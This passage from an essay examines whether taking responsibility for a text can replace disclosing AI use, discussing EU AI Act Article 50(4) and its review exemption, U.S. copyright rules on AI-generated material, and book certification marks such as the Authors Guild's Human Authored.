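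A signer who claims responsibility for a text also can't blame the tool. One reader of Staiman's article in The Scholarly Kitchen commented that authors answer for every word they submit, so whether they used AI doesn't matter. Disclosure can make this less clear, because an author who reports that ChatGPT drafted the literature review may seem to have warned readers, and so to have passed on some of the blame for an invented reference.

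A rule that makes someone responsible for the text, whoever wrote it, helps honest AI users the most. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe a peer reviewer who drafts a full assessment and asks an LLM to correct the English, which most conferences allow. Another reviewer writes every word of the review unaided but breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot. A detector would flag the first reviewer, who followed the rules. Under a responsibility rule, nobody has to decide whether a corrected sentence counts as human or AI, and a scientist who has an LLM translate her paper signs the same statement as a colleague who writes in English.

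### How Article 50(4) works

The European Union has written this reasoning into law. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*) covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. Organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate such text must tell readers so, unless the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The hospital could therefore have ChatGPT write its leaflet without telling patients, provided a pharmacist checked the leaflet and the hospital took editorial responsibility for it.

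The European Commission (2026) explains both conditions in its guidelines on Article 50. For human review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Spelling corrections, cursory approval and checks by another AI system don't count. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 and was to adopt them formally once they existed in every EU language.

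The guidelines give these examples, among others:

| What someone publishes | Must they disclose AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary of a newspaper article that the editor-in-chief has checked | No | A person reviewed it and the publisher answers for it |
| An AI translation of a person's article that someone has reviewed | No | The same |
| AI-written articles that another AI system edits and a person checks only for grammar | Yes | A grammar check is not a review of the substance |
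| A self-published AI book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed | Yes | There was no review |
| An AI-written fantasy novel | No | It doesn't inform the public on a matter of public interest |
| A news podcast in AI copies of its usual presenters' voices | Yes | The exemption for reviewed text doesn't cover voices |

The exemption also requires that a person be the last to deal with the substance. If an editor approves an article and a colleague then has an AI system rewrite part of it, the exemption no longer applies.

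According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement. Publishers who break the rule risk the same maximum fine as AI companies that fail to mark their output.

### Signing without reading

An editor can approve an article without reading it. If most signers did this, claiming responsibility would be a formality. AI makes it more tempting to skip the reading because it produces text much faster than anyone can check it.

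An editor who signs a text without reading it is just as answerable for its mistakes as one who read it carefully, and is more likely to have missed one. The lawyers who cited invented cases had signed their briefs, so judges could penalise them without asking who had drafted what.

This reply relies on punishment after the damage is done. The European exemption also requires a review, but it is hard to check whether one took place. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories without established editorial procedures must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the procedures and staff they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of any individual text. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, advises companies to be able to show that a review happened, because an informal one is hard to rely on if anyone asks.

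A regulator could still catch the worst cases from the staffing description alone. Suppose a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day, each 800 words long, and employs one reviewer for eight hours. The reviewer has 2.4 minutes per article, but reading 800 words at an ordinary speed takes more than three minutes, so the site can't have reviewed them all. If it published ten articles a day, the reviewer would have 48 minutes for each, and the regulator would need other evidence to know whether the reviewer had spent that time reviewing.

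### Errors that nobody finds

Taking responsibility for a text has no consequences for the signer if nobody finds its errors. A judge can discover an invented case in minutes, but a slanted summary of 40 studies, or a plausible figure that no source supports, may go unnoticed for years. One commenter on Staiman's article suggested that publishers run every reference list through a checking program. Another replied that the real problems are probably in the data and results, which such a program would not check.

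The signer also needs something to lose. An established newspaper has a reputation, money and an address, but someone who runs dozens of AI-written news sites under invented names can close one after a scandal and open another the next day. Such a site doesn't qualify for the European exemption, because readers can't find out who is responsible for it, but its owner is among the least likely to add the label.

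These are serious limits, but they apply to claims about who wrote a text too. ICML's hidden check caught only a small minority of the reviewers who broke its ban on LLMs, and the threat of a penalty could deter a reviewer from lying about using one only if the reviewer had something to lose. Anyone can at least look for errors without an AI detector or the writer's drafts. If 5% of the claims in a long report are wrong, someone who checks ten of them at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and someone who checks 20 has a 64% chance.

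Relying on people with something to lose puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Another commenter on Staiman's article expected publishers and funders to rely increasingly on personal and institutional reputation as submissions flooded in. An unknown researcher at a small university can sincerely take full responsibility for a paper, but an editor may still give more weight to the same promise from a well-known professor.

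### Readers who care who is speaking

A text can be true in every sentence and still mislead readers about who wrote it. A widow who learns that a chatbot wrote a friend's condolence letter will probably value it less, even if nothing in it is false, because she had taken it as a sign that the friend spent an evening thinking about her husband. The friend may be willing to answer for every word, but that doesn't replace the time and thought she believed had gone into the letter.

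In an Arizona criminal case, the apparent speaker mattered even though a person had written the words. At sentencing, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him addressed his killer with a script written by his sister. In October 2026 the law blog internetcases reported that an appeals court had overturned the sentence because of the AI-generated appearance.

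Supporters of responsibility claims can point to speechwriters. Voters know that politicians employ them but still hold politicians to the promises in their speeches, because anyone who delivers a speech adopts its words. The same can be true of a company report or newspaper editorial that AI drafted. The comparison is convincing where readers mainly want a commitment from someone, but not where they treat the words as evidence of effort, feeling or experience. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost trust in those who used AI even when a person had reviewed the output, so human review doesn't meet every objection.

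European law is stricter about AI imitations of a familiar voice or face than about AI-written prose. Article 50(4) also requires publishers to disclose deep fakes, which are AI-made images, sound or video that people could mistake for the real thing, and an editor's review doesn't remove that duty. A newspaper can print an AI-written article without a label once an editor has checked it, but it must tell listeners if it has AI read the same text in its presenters' voices. The novel in the table needs no label, although novel readers may care more about who wrote the text than readers of weather warnings do.

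### Exams, evidence and copyright

A promise that the contents are correct is not enough for an exam essay, which is evidence of what a student can do, or for a witness statement, which is evidence of what someone remembers and how sure they are. If an AI system changes "I think the car was blue" to "The car was blue", it has changed the evidence even if the car really was blue, because the statement no longer shows that the witness was unsure.

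Copyright depends on who wrote a text because it protects only what people create. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), AI-generated material gets no protection, whoever vouches for it. The Office compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem in the style of Shakespeare doesn't choose its words or rhymes. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), the head of the Office told a Senate subcommittee that a federal appeals court had confirmed the need for a human author and that the Supreme Court had declined to review the case.

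People who register a work must therefore disclose any AI-generated content beyond a trifling amount and exclude it from their claim. If ChatGPT wrote one chapter of a novel, the novelist can still claim the other chapters, and perhaps the way she selected and arranged the material. Unlike most disclosure rules, this one helps applicants who are unsure: they can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them to sort out the details.

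By May 2026 the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with such exclusions. It received roughly half a million applications a year when it issued the guidance, so this is about 0.4% of applications since then. This small share doesn't prove that people are hiding AI use, because many applications cover photographs or music, and applicants don't have to mention an AI tool that only assisted them.

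The U.S. Copyright Office relies on applicants' word, but a false or incomplete application can have legal consequences. If the Office learns that an application left out essential information, it may cancel the registration. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known. The Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* explains that the court must first ask the head of the Office whether it would have refused. Losing a registration matters because the owners of American works generally need one before they can sue for infringement. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

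The word "knowingly" protects applicants who make honest mistakes. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a mistake of law can excuse an inaccuracy just as a mistake of fact can. A novelist who sincerely believed that heavy polishing by ChatGPT did not count as AI generation might therefore keep her copyright registration.

A false application is most likely to be discovered in a lawsuit, because a defendant accused of copying a book has a strong financial reason to look for AI-written passages in it. But few works are worth suing over, so most applications don't get this scrutiny.

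### Books sold as human-written

Some readers want to know that a person wrote the book they are buying, and several organisations now sell or license a mark to show this. The best known is Human Authored, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched for its members in January 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) reports that the Guild opened it to non-member authors in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

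The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets the same threshold as the Copyright Office, so AI may have generated or changed only a trivial amount of the text. Authors may accept spelling and grammar corrections to single words but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. They may brainstorm with AI only at a very high level. Having AI develop the characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the mark even if the author writes every sentence, although the formal definition covers only the text.

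The Authors Guild confirms who the author is but does not test the book, because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. Authors sign a licence guaranteeing that the book qualifies, and anyone can look up certified titles in a public database. Non-members pay $10 per title, and each author is limited to ten titles a year without special permission. These measures would stop someone from certifying hundreds of chatbot novels, but they would not stop an author from certifying one novel that ChatGPT wrote.

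Books by People, a rival scheme in Britain, reviews a publisher's editorial practices and samples some of its titles, according to Rare Book Monthly. It told Publishers Weekly (2025) that it had rejected AI detectors as too easy to fool and too error-prone, and that it hoped to build a market for "organic literature", like the one for organic food. A food inspector can visit the farm and test the crop for pesticides, but a sample of finished novels shows little about how their authors worked.

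Friedman reports in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that Verify My Writing runs a text through Pangram, an AI detector, and awards its seal for a human score of at least 95 out of 100. An author who retold an AI's plot in their own sentences would probably pass, while one who had an LLM correct their English might not.

The organiser of another scheme says in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, "I cannot control if people lie". That scheme checks that authors have a genuine social media presence, and asks for proof of copyright if someone reports them. American copyright registration also relies on the author's own word, so this proof would be another unverified declaration.

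### Paperwork or a punishable lie

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, thinks certification is not meaningful without independent checks. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not entirely honest about using AI. She also sees no evidence that readers value a certified book more.

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about science. It uses "paper compliance" to mean meeting a reporting rule with a minimal statement that nobody can verify. In a sample of 80 recent articles from journals with AI policies, 14 disclosed AI use. Eight of the disclosures were vague acknowledgements, five described the use in more detail, and only one documented it well enough to reconstruct even part of it. The paper recommends keeping a traceable record of the work instead. Its sample is weak evidence of evasion, though, because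 it did not establish how many of the other 66 articles had involved AI.

Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, replied to Friedman that much of the economy depends on promises nobody checks in advance. An author who signs a publishing contract guarantees that the book is original, and the publisher relies on the author's liability if it isn't. On this view, a signature is useful because it makes a lie punishable if it is discovered later. An author who falsely tells followers "I wrote this myself" risks embarrassment, while one who falsely signs the Guild's licence also risks claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and probably consumer fraud. The lie could be discovered years after publication, while the book is still on sale, because drafts can leak, co-authors can fall out and detectors can improve.

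Rasenberger is right that unverified promises can be valuable, but comparing the mark with publishing contracts makes it look more enforceable than it is. An author whose novel is plagiarised has a strong reason to complain and a text to compare, but if ChatGPT wrote the novel, there may be nobody with either. Rasenberger also says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no reserve for legal battles. Even if the Guild had collected the $10 fee on all 5,000 titles, it would have raised $50,000, at most half the cost of one case. Its threat to punish false claims therefore depends mainly on cheaper measures, such as asking Amazon to remove a book.

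Researchers could test both views. For the Guild's mark, they could sample certified books from the public database, match them with uncertified books of the same genre and year, and run a good detector on both groups. Friedman guesses that between a quarter and a half of non-fiction now contains some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. If 25% of uncertified books and 5% of certified ones contained such text, readers could learn something useful from the mark. If about 25% of both groups did, Friedman would be right.

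A difference between marked and unmarked manuscripts would not show that signing had changed anyone's behaviour, because authors who avoid AI are more likely to apply for the mark. To test that, a publisher could ask a random half of its authors to sign a guarantee and then compare the two groups' manuscripts. Detecting a fall from 25% to 15% in the share of manuscripts that use AI would take about 250 manuscripts in each group. The closest existing evidence, ICML's random assignment of reviewers, suggests that people who agree to a ban use somewhat less AI.

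Supporting Rasenberger's view also requires cases in which someone was caught and the signature affected the consequences. German exam rules offer some support, since a written declaration can justify a heavier penalty. For the Guild, such a case might involve an author who paid damages for a false guarantee. For copyright, it might involve a court that disregarded a registration because the author had hidden AI-written chapters. If institutions kept discovering false statements and did nothing, that would suggest the signatures are only paperwork.
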